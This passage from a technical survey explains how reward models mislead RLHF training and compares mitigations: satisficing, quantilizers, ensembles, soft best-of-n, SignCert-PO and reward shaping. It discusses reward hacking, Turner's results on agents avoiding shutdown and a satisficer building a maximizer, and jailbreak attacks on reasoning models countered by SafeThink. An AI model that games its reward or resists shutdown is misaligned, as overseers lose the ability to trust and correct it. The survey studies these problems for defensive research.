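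The reward models failed more clearly on jargon. In the training data, people chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time. On the new pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, usually because they scored the answer with more jargon higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and AI judges, so these results don't show how a trained assistant would behave.

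Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train four assistants from the same Llama 3 8B chat model, each on that model's own responses as ranked by a different reward model. All four used more lists and bold text than the original model. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's training data led to more bold text than filtering the data did, and adding both bold and list pairs led to more of both features. Imitation of outside text can't explain these differences, since all four assistants started from the same model and learned only from its responses.

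The behavior of the assistant trained with the filtered reward model is harder to explain, because that reward model showed almost no preference for lists in the test. Perhaps lists tended to appear in answers that were longer or better in other ways.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with a model that used less formatting. Training on fresh responses repeatedly drawn from the current model produced a stronger bias than one round of ordinary DPO. After the first 20,000 prompts, the bias was already about as strong as ordinary DPO produced with 60,000. PPO also trains on fresh responses, and it too produced a stronger bias than ordinary DPO.

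### Length: a bias that outgrows its data

Length is the best-documented bias of this kind. Zhang and colleagues compared the average number of words in preferred and rejected answers:

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 | 160 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 |

Some of this difference is justified, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But reward models also rely on length where they have learned little else. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked the gap between the scores that reward models gave the two answers in each training pair, over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero on most pairs. Most of the pairs that the models ranked correctly and with confidence were ones where people preferred the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes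 favoured a longer answer that people had rejected. A simple feature like length may therefore supply most of the difference in score on a near-tie.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites work from 2020 in which answers grew increasingly longer than those of the fine-tuned starting model during training, and work from 2024 in which a trained model's answers became longer than the ones in its training data. Imitation alone would not be expected to make answers longer than those in the data, so these results are more direct evidence of optimization than the rise of "underscore" is.

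## Would an agent that accepts "good enough" avoid the problem?

An agent that accepts any option above a threshold has no reason to act on small differences between the options that pass. Researchers call such an agent a satisficer. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon looked in 1955 for models of choice that fit the information and computing power people and animals have, and suggested judging outcomes simply by whether they reach a threshold. In 1956 he coined "satisficing" by combining "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a model of an animal searching for food.

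Simon proposed accepting "good enough" because finding the best option takes more knowledge and calculation than most creatures can manage. With a reward model, a computer can easily score a thousand answers and find the highest, but the errors in the scores may be larger than the differences between them. A rule designed to save effort won't necessarily protect against those errors.

### A threshold turns small gaps into ties

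Suppose a developer accepts any kettle answer that scores at least 1.30. The vinegar answer (1.34) and the citric acid answer (1.32) both pass, so the gap of 0.02 no longer matters. At a threshold of 1.33, only the vinegar answer passes. A small gap therefore matters only when the threshold falls between the two scores, and then one answer is accepted and the other rejected, however small the gap is.

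When several answers pass, the agent needs another rule to choose between them. A natural one is to take the first acceptable option. If the developer samples responses from the reference policy one at a time and stops at the first that passes, the result is Dymetman's filtered model, which is the reference policy with its failing responses removed. The choice among passing responses then depends on the reference policy's probabilities rather than on noise in the reward model.

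An agent with a threshold but no rule for choosing among the options that meet it can still pick the highest-scoring one, which always passes if any option does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, also warns in *New paper* (2015) that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. For example, an agent that has to earn at least a million dollars could hand the job to a trading program that earns as much as it can, whatever the effect on the market.

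### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a specific rule for choosing among good options. A quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. This distribution might describe what a person would do in the same situation. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero its choice approaches the highest-scoring option.

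The rule limits how much more common any harmful option can become. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each probability in it by q to make them add up to 1. Options below the cutoff get zero, and an option that straddles the cutoff gets only the share that fits. For every option, then,

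Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each option has a cost c(a), never negative, that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

At q = 0.01, a harm with a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution has a probability of at most one in 10,000. This bound holds even if the harmful option has the highest score.

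According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. It is optimal because it gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows before giving any to lower-scoring ones.

A KL penalty gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats raised the probability of one kind of response from one in a billion to one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have raised it to at most one in ten million.

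The guarantee depends on the hidden cost never being negative, which means that the score can overrate options but not underrate them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens otherwise. Suppose the part of an option's value that the score omits averages −k under the trusted distribution and is never higher than c. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least

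average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

At q = 0.01 and c = 1, the last term alone is 99. If c has no limit, there is no guarantee. For example, half the options might have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. These effects average to zero under the trusted distribution, but if the harmful half has the higher scores, the quantilizer picks only from that half.

The basic bound is useful for limiting rare disasters. It does not cover ordinary noise, because such noise causes errors in both directions. It would also be of little use for near-ties, where a hundred times a small average error may exceed the largest error that could occur.

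### Best-of-n obeys the same kind of bound

Best-of-n can select a response only if the response appears among the n draws. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. A response with probability D(y) under the reference policy therefore appears, and wins, with a probability of at most n × D(y). Multiplying by cost and adding up as before gives

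expected cost under best-of-n ≤ n × expected cost under the reference policy

Best-of-100 thus has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A combined method draws N responses and picks one at random from the k highest-scoring. Each draw then has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the multiplier is N/k. Picking at random from the top ten of a thousand gives a multiplier of 100 and comes close to the quantilizer.

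The two methods treat small gaps differently. Suppose the vinegar and citric acid answers each make up 2% of the reference policy's responses and have the two highest scores. The table shows how often each method picks vinegar when it picks one of the two.

| Cost multiplier | Best-of-n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 50% |
| 25 | 62% | 50% |
| 50 | 73% | 100% |
| 100 | 88% | 100% |

Neither best-of-n nor the quantilizer uses the size of the gap between the two answers. Best-of-n favours vinegar whenever both answers appear in the same batch, which happens more often as n grows. The quantilizer ignores the gap until its cutoff falls between the two answers, and then it never picks citric acid.

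For the same multiplier, the quantilizer also favors high scores more strongly than taking the best of several draws. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of responses average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 draws averages 2.51. The quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, but the best of 100 draws falls outside it about 37% of the time. With independent errors, the same fraction of the score advantage is real under either method, so the quantilizer's responses also turn out worse on average than their scores suggest.

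Quantilizing also doesn't remove a bias shared by many responses. In the earlier model of a friendly opening line, best-of-100 raised the share of friendly responses from 50% to 62%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would raise it to 63%. It picks at random among the responses that clear its cutoff, but friendly responses clear it more often. The cost bound doesn't help here, because it only limits the friendly share to a hundred times 50%, which is more than 100%.

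Repetition weakens the protection further. Over a million independent conversations, a one-in-a-million harm would happen once on average under the trusted distribution and up to a hundred times under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The problem is worse for plans with many steps. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of steps can become 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the trusted distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent instead quantilizes once over whole plans at q = 0.1, any plan becomes at most 10 times more likely, but this requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

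### Where does the trusted distribution come from?

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find quantilizers appealing because nobody has to check each option, but ask how a developer would obtain the trusted distribution and the error bound that quantilizers need. They assume the developer knows that the score's average error under the trusted distribution is below some c. A quantilizer then overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/q on average. If c is 0.1 and the developer will accept an average overestimate of 1, q should be 0.1.

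c is hard to estimate because rare errors can dominate it. An error of 100,000 that occurs once in a million responses adds 0.1 to the average, and a test on a thousand responses would almost certainly miss it. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that adjusting q in one direction seems to keep improving performance while the risk grows, until something fails, possibly without warning.

For a chat assistant, the reference policy is the obvious choice of trusted distribution. It may rarely cause disasters, but if it flatters users in half its responses, a quantilizer based on it can flatter them in all of its responses. The reference policy also rarely produces exceptional work. If only one response in a billion solves a problem, the developer must draw about a billion responses to find it, and with q set to one in a billion, the quantilizer's bound on harm allows harms to become up to a billion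 times more common.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores, using recordings of people's play as the trusted distribution. In Mountain Car, the agent earned reward for moving right, but the intended goal was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, a robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the intended goal was to stay up and travel. In Video Pinball, the agent earned the game's points, but true performance excluded points from a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers.

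Reinforcement learning exploited the faulty score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat an agent that imitated all the recordings. Imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Scarce data may partly explain imitation's advantage, since the top tenth of the 380 pinball recordings contains only 38 games.

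### Would the agent keep its limits?

A satisficer might build a maximizer, but a quantilizer has some protection against doing so. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will seldom build one if that would be very unusual under the trusted distribution. If an action drawn from that distribution has a one in a million chance of building a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. But if the trusted distribution describes how programmers work, writing software that maximizes a score is common, so the bound gives little protection.

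Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. They note that existing results on how an agent can trust its successors cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers with a fixed threshold.

Accepting less than the maximum also doesn't remove incentives to gain power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. He then extends the argument to many other decision-making procedures. The extension requires only that the procedure be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

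A small example shows why a threshold doesn't help. Suppose an agent can reach five outcomes, one by accepting shutdown and four by staying on. If the goal assigns the outcomes random scores, a maximizer accepts shutdown one time in five. A satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes above its threshold accepts shutdown equally often, because each outcome is equally likely to score high enough. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of four, both would accept shutdown one time in a hundred. Turner likewise finds that the tendency strengthens as the power at stake grows.

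A quantilizer can resist this if the trusted distribution favours shutdown and q is large enough. Suppose the distribution assigns 80% probability to accepting shutdown and 5% to each of the other four outcomes. Averaged over random goals, a quantilizer accepts shutdown 80% of the time at q = 0.5, 30% at q = 0.1 and 20% at q = 0.05, the same rate as the maximizer.

These results come from counting possible goals. They show that a threshold alone gives no reason to expect an agent to accept shutdown. But developers don't pick goals at random, so we can't infer from these results how often a trained agent would resist it.

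### Small losses can add up

Under a milder proposal, the agent still ranks options by score but treats two as tied unless their scores differ by more than some amount δ. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce formalized such preferences in 1956 and named them semiorders.

Under a semiorder, strict preference is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but indifference is not. With δ = 0.05 and scores of 1.34, 1.30 and 1.26, the first answer ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. Likewise, the coffee drinker couldn't taste one more grain of sugar but could taste the difference many grains made.

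An agent that compares only neighbouring options can therefore end up with a much worse option than it started with. Suppose a developer replaces an assistant whenever a cheaper version scores within 0.05 of the current one, and each replacement scores 0.04 lower. Users would choose each version over its replacement only 51% of the time. After a hundred replacements the score has fallen by 4, and by the Bradley–Terry formula users would choose the original over the latest version 98% of the time.

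The loss depends on how the developer breaks ties. If each replacement were equally likely to be 0.04 better or 0.04 worse, a hundred replacements would typically raise or lower the score by about 0.4. The loss reaches 4 only because cheaper versions are consistently worse. A developer can prevent this drift by comparing every new version with a fixed baseline, which limits the total loss to 0.05. Requiring each new version to beat the current one by more than 0.05 also prevents the drift, but it rejects a hundred improvements of 0.04 that would be worthwhile together.

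Noise makes it hard to choose δ. In the earlier retraining experiment, the gap between two replies varied with a standard deviation of 0.22. When the true gap is zero, noise of that size would produce a measured gap above 0.05 about 82% of the time, so if the agent ignored only gaps smaller than that, noise would still decide most exact ties. Ignoring gaps up to 0.43 would correctly treat 95% of exact ties as ties, but it would also treat replies as tied when up to 61% of people prefer one of them.

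### Learning when to stop looking

Satisficing helps more clearly when an agent has to learn the value of its options by trying them. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Reverdy and colleagues start from a classic result about agents that try to maximize their total reward. Over T choices, when rewards follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, such an agent must eventually try each inferior option about

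(2σ²/Δ²) × log T

times, where Δ is the gap between that option's average and the best one's. With σ = 1 and a million choices, a gap of 2 requires about 7 tries, while a gap of 0.02 requires about 69,000. Most of that effort goes into separating options that hardly differ.

Reverdy and colleagues redefine loss so that a choice causes one only when the option's average reward, m, falls below a threshold, M. The loss is then M − m. If M is 1.30 and the averages are 1.34 and 1.32, neither option causes any loss, so the agent need not find out which is better. If M lies between the best and second-best averages, only the best option is acceptable, and the agent has to identify it, as in the original problem.

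A threshold on reward isn't enough, because an agent could still keep trying to become more certain that it has reached the threshold. An agent told to make ten cups of tea might count them repeatedly, since each count slightly lowers the chance of a mistake. Reverdy and colleagues therefore add a threshold for confidence. An agent that accepts, say, 95% confidence can stop exploring after a finite number of tries, while one that demands certainty explores indefinitely. They adapt a standard bandit algorithm to these goals and prove that it is efficient when rewards follow bell curves.

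The threshold also has to be within reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that values each option as

share of past tries × (average reward − S)

where S is the level the agent aspires to. Suppose the agent has chosen vinegar 20% of the time and citric acid 80%, with average rewards of 1.34 and 1.32. If S is 1.30, vinegar's value is 0.008 and citric acid's is 0.016, so the agent sticks with citric acid. Familiarity decides between two acceptable options.

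If S is 1.40, both options fall short of it and their values become −0.012 and −0.064. The agent switches to vinegar, whose value then falls as its share of tries grows, and eventually switches back. It would never settle, and in the long run it would choose vinegar about 57% of the time. The paper finds that exploration generally does not settle when the aspiration is too high, so it also examines adjusting S based on experience.

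### Aiming for a range

An agent that accepts any score above a threshold will accept suspiciously high scores along with good ones. In the earlier example where the reward model made errors only on mediocre responses, responses that scored 4 were worse on average than responses that scored 2. An agent that aimed for scores near 2 would do better than one that accepted everything above 2 and happened to choose the highest.

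In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that aim for such a range. The user specifies an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable averages for one or more measures. In their example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. The agent does no better by buying more fruit or paying a lower price.

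The agent first works out which average results it can reach from each situation. At each step it freely picks a candidate action. If that action would take the expected result out of the acceptable set, the agent chooses randomly between it and another action that brings the expected result back. For example, if the target is 10 and the candidate averages 14, the agent can toss a coin between it and an action that averages 6. After each step it sets a new aspiration that it can still achieve. Dima and colleagues prove that this method always meets the original aspiration on average, though a single attempt can miss it, as both outcomes of the coin toss do.

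Usually many actions are adequate, so this design also needs a rule for choosing among them. Dima and colleagues regard choosing at random as a safety measure, because an action picked at random is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. Dima and colleagues also suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy or that avoid situations in which the agent could cause great disorder. They advise against maximizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the problems they want to avoid. Instead, they combine the criteria into a score that only adjusts how likely each action is to be picked at random.

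The method requires a complete model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. The numerical tests measured how quickly one part of the algorithm finishes in small random environments with two actions per step. They don't show whether the resulting behaviour is safer. Nobody could yet apply the method directly to an assistant that writes free text.

### Safety thresholds in language models

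*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a looser form of satisficing to language models, maximizing one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. In its test, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored their harmlessness between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The paper concludes from this that a developer can set the threshold at −12 instead of pushing the score higher.

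While the model is writing, the method, SITAlign, samples continuations of several possible next tokens to estimate each token's final reward on every measure. It then raises the probability of tokens that lead to higher reward, giving each secondary measure only as much weight as it needs to meet its threshold, or zero if it already passes. SITAlign improved by 22.3% on the best earlier method for combining several rewards, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its responses at least as helpful as a comparison response, while meeting the harmlessness threshold. With humour as the secondary measure, the improvement was about 10%.

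Only the secondary measures have a threshold, so the exponential odds formula still applies to small gaps in helpfulness. Maximizing helpfulness could also favor the harmful responses that pass. If 10% of passing responses were harmful, a batch of twenty would contain at least one about 88% of the time, and on a dangerous request that response might well be the most helpful. SITAlign's threshold also applies to an average, so a mixture of very safe and unsafe continuations can satisfy it.

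Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, use a threshold to decide when to intervene. They studied models that reason about text and images before answering. Training for better reasoning had made some of them easier to trick into harmful answers. On Hades, a benchmark of such attacks, the success rate was 19% against one base model and 69% against R1-Onevision, the reasoning model built from it.

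The SafeThink method scores each reasoning step with a safety reward model and leaves unchanged any step that passes, however narrowly. If a step fails, SafeThink discards it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the model continue. This cut the success rate of the Hades attacks on R1-Onevision to 5.7%. On another benchmark, the attack success rate for LlamaV-o1 fell from 63% to 5.7%. Accuracy on a set of visual mathematics problems fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

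Much of the improvement came from the inserted phrase. When Ghosal and colleagues drew up to 20 candidates for the next step without it and kept the safest (best-of-n), that candidate's score stayed below the threshold, because under attack the models almost never produced a safe step. With the phrase, two candidates were enough. A quantilizer that used the same model as its trusted distribution would also have failed because, like best-of-n, it can't select an option that the model hardly ever produces.

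## Which changes to rewards and selection keep noise from deciding?

None of the methods tested so far can reliably tell a real small lead from an accidental one, but several limit the effect of accidental leads. Tie-aware losses do this during reward model training. Developers can also do it later, when they combine scores, select a response, update the assistant or rescale the reward.

Suppose a reward model scores candidate A at 1.00 and candidate B at 0.98, and each score has a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.14. With no other information about the candidates, A has a 56% chance of really being better, yet best-of-n always picks A over B.

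### Scoring with several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces any error that differs between them. If five models with independent errors gave the same average scores, 1.00 and 0.98, the chance that A is better would rise to 62%. Putting the gap two standard errors above zero would take 200 such models.

A cheaper approach is to train a few models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average with the lowest score from any model and with a penalized average:

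penalized score = average − λ × variance across the models

In one experiment, researchers trained five small reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With up to 12,500 draws, best-of-n reached a gold score up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single model. Using the plain average of the five scores still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or a penalized average did not. Under PPO, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered its final gold score.

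Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make low scores more probable but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original probabilities. The worst result the adversary can cause is

pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

where the average covers the different models' scores, r. For a very large β this equals the plain average, and for a very small β it equals the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, though the two could differ.

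In the example, suppose the five models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 for each candidate. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.05 for both, so the scores become 0.95 and 0.93 and A still always wins. The penalty changes the winner only if the models' scores vary more for A than for B. If B's standard deviation were 0.05, its penalty would be 0.0125 and it would win by 0.0175.

Five scores give only a rough estimate of a variance, however. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at 71%, or about 0.035 on a penalty of 0.05. That is more than the gap between A and B, so the choice between them can depend on noise in the measured disagreement instead of noise in the scores.

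The minimum is also unreliable when reward models have different zero points. Suppose one model scores A and B at 1.00 and 0.98, and another scores them at 5.90 and 6.10. Both minimums come from the first model, so A wins, although the second model's margin for B is ten times the first model's margin for A. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) corrected for this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. They still found the minimum worse than the average, the median, and the average minus the standard deviation.

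### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning.

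Neither kind of ensemble prevented the assistant from exploiting errors shared by every member of the ensemble. Summaries were too short when the summarizer was optimized for factual accuracy and too long when it was optimized for general quality. Chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model overrates answers with lists by 0.3. The scores would be the same if lists really made answers 0.3 better, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell the two cases apart.

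They also calculate how much error averaging leaves. For J models whose errors have a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ,

variance of the average's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

As J grows, this variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between A and B would stay at or above 0.10 no matter how many models the developer added. If the average gap stayed at 0.02, the chance that A is better would never exceed 58%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, four models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would.

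In another test, five reward models were used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the plain average of the models' scores gave a right answer for 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by either the minimum or the penalized average gave one for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using all five models beat using one by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The answers came from a very small language model that was right 3% of the time, so the test can't rule out larger differences between the rules elsewhere.

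Shared errors also limit ensembles during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned mathematics from the judgements of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. An ensemble can therefore remove much of the noise but leave a bias intact. Each extra member also adds computation to training and scoring.

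### Selecting less sharply

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) keeps a single reward model and changes how the scores determine the winner. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy and picks response i with probability

exp(rᵢ/T) / [exp(r₁/T) + … + exp(rₙ/T)]

where T is a temperature. Close to zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high temperature it picks at random. Unlike ordinary best-of-n or a quantilizer, it uses the size of the gap between scores. With two candidates, the higher-scoring one wins this often:

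| Temperature | Scores of 1.00 and 0.98 | Scores of 1.00 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 62% |

A temperature of 0.1, the same as the standard error, leaves the near-tie almost even but still settles the clear difference.

Soft selection preserves variety and keeps a slight bias from producing the same choice for every user, but it doesn't make the choice more accurate. If A's true lead averages 0.02, always picking A gains 0.01 over a coin toss, while soft selection at a temperature of 0.1 gains only 0.001.

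As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the policy given by the exponential odds formula, with the temperature T in place of β. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n, where sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats, soft best-of-n needs 14 draws at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55,000 at 0.1. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer draws may be enough in practice.

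Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study regret, the true value that a method loses compared with the best possible policy. With unlimited draws, they prove these upper bounds:

soft selection: √E_T × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + T × log C_true

hard selection: √E_max × (√C_proxy + √C_true)

C_true is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of giving a truly best response, and C_proxy is the same quantity for a top-scoring response. E_max is the largest squared error in the scores. E_T equals T × log(average of exp(error²/T)). It approaches the average squared error at high temperatures and E_max at low ones.

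The bound is lower for soft selection than for hard selection when a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, C_proxy and C_true are both 100, and most errors are 0.01 but a very rare one is 0.04. The bound is then 0.80 for hard selection and about 0.43 for soft selection at a temperature of 0.05. If every error were the same size, the bound would be lower for hard selection.

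A smaller upper bound on loss doesn't prove that a method loses less, and these bounds are often too loose to be useful. With errors of 0.1, as in the example of A and B, both bounds would exceed 1, the largest possible loss. Aminian and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts from a safety dataset and a language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n became large, and soft selection reduced the fall.

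The main drawback of soft selection appears when one response is good and many are mediocre. If one response scores 1.00 and 31 others score 0.50, soft selection picks the best one 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. At 0.2, it picks that response only 28% of the time, because the other 31 together get most of the probability.

### Discounting advantages whose sign could flip

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which estimates how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage.

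A typical reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, its features. A final layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights change by a vector of length τ, a response's advantage changes by at most τ times the distance between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

radius = |advantage| / distance from the group's average features

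The advantage here is the score minus the group average, without division by the spread. SignCert-PO assumes that the weights could be wrong by any vector of length up to ε, and replaces each advantage with its worst case by multiplying it by

1 − ε/radius

Suppose a group consists of A and B, and each has features at a distance of 2 from the average. Their advantages are 0.01 and −0.01, so the radius is 0.005. If the gap between their advantages were 0.5 instead of 0.02, the radius would be 0.125. With ε at 0.01, the multiplier is −1 for the narrow gap and 0.92 for the wide one.

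A negative multiplier reverses the update, so training would favour B, the lower-scoring response. Ono and colleagues deliberately set ε so that a chosen share of each batch has a negative multiplier, and in one set of tests that share was 40%. A gap too small to trust therefore still determines the direction of the update, but in reverse. Replacing negative multipliers with zero would make training ignore such gaps, but they did not test that version.

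The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. Dr. GRPO is the same training method without SignCert-PO's multiplier, and the ensemble uses the penalized average of three reward models.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
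| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training went badly. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it did no better than Dr. GRPO, and a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because its members were smaller, to keep the total size comparable. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method using the gold model's outputs. A developer working with real people would have to collect more human judgements to do the same.

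SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty. With the penalty's coefficient β at 0.001, the gold score collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used. A large radius also doesn't mean that an advantage has the correct sign. If a reward model has firmly learned to favour long answers, small changes to its weights won't flip the sign of a long answer's advantage, and SignCert-PO will leave that update almost unchanged.

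### Flattening high rewards

A developer can also rescale the reward so that differences between high-scoring responses count for little. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR):

new reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy to the same prompt. The new reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the trained model's response beats the reference response. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal and levels off as it approaches 1.

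If A and B both score about 3 points above the reference response, their gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0009. With a β of 0.01, the exponential odds formula would then put A's share of their combined probability at 52% instead of 88%. If both scored about the same as the reference response, the gap would be 0.005 and A's share 62%. The curve's slope is never more than a quarter, so part of this protection is the same as making β four times larger.

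Fu and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2 2B using PPO with a weak KL penalty and compared each with the starting model on AlpacaEval. After one pass through the data, the version trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, and the PAR version won 70.8%. Rescaling scores using the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%. Capping the raw score at a fixed value also reduced overoptimization, and lower caps reduced it more.

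PAR's main benefit is preventing collapse. Fu and colleagues report that it did little to improve the best version reached during training, and that it helped less with Qwen3 4B, which didn't collapse on raw scores. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which they attribute to GRPO's lack of a critic. A critic is a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards, and extreme scores can destabilize it. Another reason may be that GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which largely restores the gaps that PAR shrinks.

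### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

Flattening treats differences at the top as untrustworthy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, instead try to measure them better. They consider responses whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a reward model that gives the right set of scores but may assign them to the wrong responses. Ideal training with a KL penalty then produces an average true value of

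∫ v(u) × exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1, where v(u) is the true value of the response that scores u. The exponential factor gives high scores most of the weight. At a β of 0.01, a perfect reward model yields an average of 0.99. Reversing the order of the top tenth lowers it to 0.91, while reversing the bottom tenth has almost no effect. The loss from errors within the top tenth can never exceed 0.1, however, because every response in that group is good.

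Zhang and colleagues score answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Two very good answers often meet the same criteria and tie. To separate them, another model compares the two top-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them and adds or revises criteria. This repeats with the new top two.

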